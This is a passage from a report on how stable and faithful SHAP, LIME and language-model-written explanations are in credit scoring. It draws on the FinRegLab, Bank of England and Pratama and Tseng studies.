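Measuring stability requires a way to compare lists of variables. The simplest is to count the variables that two lists share. Kendall's tau also accounts for order. It is the share of pairs of variables that both lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) also uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a score divided by its mean. If a variable's importance is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three resamples, the coefficient is 0.2.

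A length score means little without an accuracy score, so researchers often use RuleFit as a benchmark for short rule sets. Usefulness is the hardest criterion to measure. The survey by Lumadjeng and colleagues recorded preferences, which are weaker evidence of usefulness than observing someone score an applicant with a rule.

### Testing tools on declined card applicants

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, ran the largest public test on lending data with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. FinRegLab published the results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023. The team tested tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

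The data were credit bureau records of Americans who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Default meant serious delinquency or a charge-off on any card, or a bankruptcy, within 24 months of opening the card. An XGBoost model with all 652 variables had an AUC of 0.871, a neural network 0.860, and a logistic regression with 44 variables 0.820. The team drew 3,000 applicants whose default risk, as estimated by XGBoost, was above a 10% cutoff, and used each explanation tool to identify four variables behind each refusal.

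Blattner and colleagues applied the two tests of agreement with the model. For the neighbour test, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named variables and counted how many the model would approve, so a lower share is better. For the other, they moved the four variables in the applicant's favour and counted how many people fell below the cutoff. They included four randomly chosen variables as a benchmark:

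| Source of the four variables | Neighbours approved, complex models | Applicants moved below cutoff, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Applicants moved below cutoff, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was little better than choosing variables at random. Part of the problem may be that some tools ranked variables by absolute value, so a variable that had lowered the applicant's risk could appear among the reasons for refusal. A lender can correct this in one line of code. SHAP tools that ignored the sign had neighbour approval rates of 15% to 24%, far worse than SHAP tools that kept it.

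On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbour test, while LIME did better at finding changes that got people approved. LIME fits a linear model, which suits a model that is linear in the log-odds. An explanation can also pass the neighbour test by naming variables that are correlated with the real causes of a refusal. For example, applicants with high utilisation usually have high balances too, so naming the balance could pass the test even if the model never used it.

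Even with the best tools, only 13% of people crossed the cutoff. Many applicants were far above it, and changing four variables has little effect in a model that uses hundreds. Credit variables also move together. Someone who pays down her cards lowers her current balance, average balance and utilisation at once, but the test changed only the variables on the list.

### Tools that pass and still disagree

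The SHAP tools that kept the sign all beat the random benchmark, so a lender could defend any of them. But on the complex models, two of these tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four variables for the same applicant, and two LIME tools shared 0.3.

The SHAP tools shared only 2.4 of four variables on average for the logistic regression, which is harder to justify because the calculation is simple. With the other variables held at their observed values, a variable's contribution to the log-odds is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. The tools probably differed in their reference records or in which variables they considered, and one company allowed only continuous variables with a consistent direction. The simulated bureau study in the section on declined applicants also found that explanations of a fixed model changed with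 the choice of reference applicants.

Some of the disagreement disappears when the variables are grouped, as they are on a real notice. For example, 30 days late and 60 days late on a mortgage would both become "late payments". With 14 groups based on the type of information, the signed SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 of four reasons for the complex models. With only four groups, based on the loan product, they agreed on 3.1. But all nine tools together, including the poor ones, agreed on 3.5 with those four groups, so that much agreement doesn't show that the tools are good. Pairs of matching variables from the signed SHAP tools had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, which suggests that many of the differing reasons were related.

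The team also asked the companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For XGBoost, the companies' answers averaged 62 changes per applicant and got 36% of applicants approved. The most successful answer got 98% approved, but with an average of 235 changes per applicant. For the logistic regression, one company got everyone approved with four changes, but over half of these were larger or smaller than any change in the historical data, so no applicant could use the advice.

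For 37% of the applicants declined by XGBoost, the changes a company proposed had no variable in common with its reasons for refusal. Those applicants could get entirely different answers from a US notice and the kind of explanation the EU court suggested.

Blattner and colleagues stress that nobody knew the true drivers, so they could only compare tools with one another and with chance. Their data provider also hid some variable names, so they could not test how variables are translated into the wording of a notice. FinRegLab's later policy analysis, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (December 2023), argued that adjusting market practice and regulation for machine learning could also address longstanding concerns about older credit models.

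### The Bank of England's mortgage model

An earlier Bank of England working paper, *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), reported a similar exercise. It explained a machine learning model of mortgage default with a method called Quantitative Input Influence. The method changes the model's inputs, records the outputs and estimates Shapley values from the results, without examining the model's internal workings. According to a summary by Jung and Bracke (2019), the work used data on 6 million UK mortgages and found that largely the same variables drove a simple model and a complex one.

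The most influential variables included the size of the loan relative to the value of the house and the current interest rate, in line with earlier research on default. This agreement is reassuring, but the check is easy to pass because almost any competent mortgage model would rely on those two variables.

Explanations varied a lot between groups of loans because the model was nonlinear, so Bracke and colleagues grouped the loans by their explanations. For a supervisor, this is a useful middle ground between one ranking for the whole portfolio and a separate explanation for each loan. They also ran simulations on data outside the model's training and test sets, and concluded that notable uncertainties about the model remained.

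In June 2026, *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, applied four explanation methods to a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. In one dataset, most variables were weakly related, with a median correlation of about 0.20, and a few were strongly related, a pattern the post describes as typical of credit-risk data. Including the linear regression is sensible because anyone can read its weights and check the four methods against them.

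### Rare defaults

Mortgage borrowers seldom default. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) examined how this affects explanations. They made defaulters progressively rarer in data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and found that both LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable. Two public credit datasets gave similar results.

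A likely reason is that the model has less to learn from when defaults are rare. In a group of 1,000 borrowers, the standard error of the group's log-odds of default is 0.08 if 20% of them default and 0.32 if 1% do. The larger error is enough to swap the order of two variables with similar effects. The model then changes from one sample to the next, so a correct explanation of it has to change too.

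The source of the instability therefore matters. LIME has failed if it gives two answers about one decision by one model. But if the reasons change because the bank refitted its model, the new reasons may accurately describe the new model, and Regulation B requires lenders to report the factors they actually used. The bank could still end up giving different reasons to similar people in successive years. Reporting broader groups of variables would reduce this problem, because refits tend to move weight between near-duplicate variables.

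*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found that the stability of LIME explanations on the German credit data varied by type of model. On a scale where higher is more stable, a random forest scored 0.79, CatBoost 0.71, XGBoost 0.65 and LightGBM 0.64. SHAP explanations scored higher than LIME's throughout. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) examined models that weight each loan by the cost of getting it wrong, and warned that unstable explanations can confuse customers who are trying to improve their credit records.

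### Explanations written by a language model

A list of Shapley values means little to most applicants, so some researchers have proposed having a language model turn the list into a written explanation. Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* and checked the explanations it wrote.

One credit model combined two XGBoost models, LightGBM, CatBoost and a neural network. On 6,517 test loans from a public dataset, it had an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.940 for a random forest and 0.866 for logistic regression. At the chosen cutoffs, it caught six more of the 1,422 defaulters than the random forest and wrongly declined four fewer good applicants. Because a small neural network blends the five models, TreeSHAP could not be used, and Shapley values had to be estimated by sampling.

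The prompt to Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model from 2023, listed the top four variables by average rescaled SHAP and LIME score, with the direction and size of each. It asked for two or three sentences that named at least three variables. The model's settings ruled out random variation in the wording.

Pratama and Tseng then applied three checks, which a short program could run on every letter:

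- **Membership:** every variable in the text was among those in the prompt.
- **Direction:** the text gives each variable the same direction as the scores do.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the variable with the largest score.

They report one case. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of 92,000 wanted to borrow 92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The text failed all three checks:

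| Variable | Score | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | not mentioned |
| Renting | positive | raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | raises risk, though not among the four in the prompt |

The text reversed the effects of three of the four factors it named and left out the obvious one, a loan as large as a year's income. It was fluent and gave the right overall level of risk, so a loan officer could easily have passed it on. Pratama and Tseng suspect that Phi-2 relied on common ideas about credit, such as that ventures are risky, but one case can't confirm this or establish a failure rate. A stronger model might well avoid the error. Pratama and Tseng recommend running the checks on every text and sending a fixed template when a text fails. A US notice needs only the principal reasons, so the template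 may be all a lender needs.

Their diagnosis of the scores is less convincing. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten variables, but their rankings of those eight had a Kendall's tau of only 0.43 (20 pairs in the same order and 8 reversed). They rightly object that averaging two such rankings produces an order that neither method supports. But they also call the direction of income "close to a coin flip", because its scores had the same sign for only 53% of applicants. Scores measure the difference from an average, so even if higher income always lowers predicted risk, the scores will show income raising the risk of low earners and lowering that of high earners. Utilisation on a scorecard would look just as unstable. To test whether the direction is reliable for one applicant, they would have had to explain her decision repeatedly on resampled data.

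Four variables covered only 72% of an applicant's total contributions on average, and it typically took six to reach 80%.

### Accurate explanations of the wrong model

In the same system, a past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, although it was one of the strongest variables in the logistic regression. The data also include a loan grade, which Pratama and Tseng say partly reflects the borrower's credit history. The ensemble took the information from the grade and hardly used the default flag. A notice based on the ensemble's scores would correctly leave out the past default, so the applicant would not learn that it had lowered her grade.

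The problem is worse when the model relies on something the lender couldn't have known when it made the loan. In *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) fitted XGBoost to Lending Club loans and classified 99.7% of test cases correctly. For one borrower, LIME's explanation was that total payments of $18,127.90 were above a threshold of $13,550.68 and that the lender had recovered no money after a default. Both are facts about how the loan turned out, like some of the inputs to the 42-variable loan equation in the previous section.

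Hadji Misheva and colleagues presented this explanation as reasoning that developers could pass on to users. It may well be faithful to the model, and it could score highly on tests of agreement and stability. But a credit officer who read it would have seen at once that it relies on payments no applicant has made yet.
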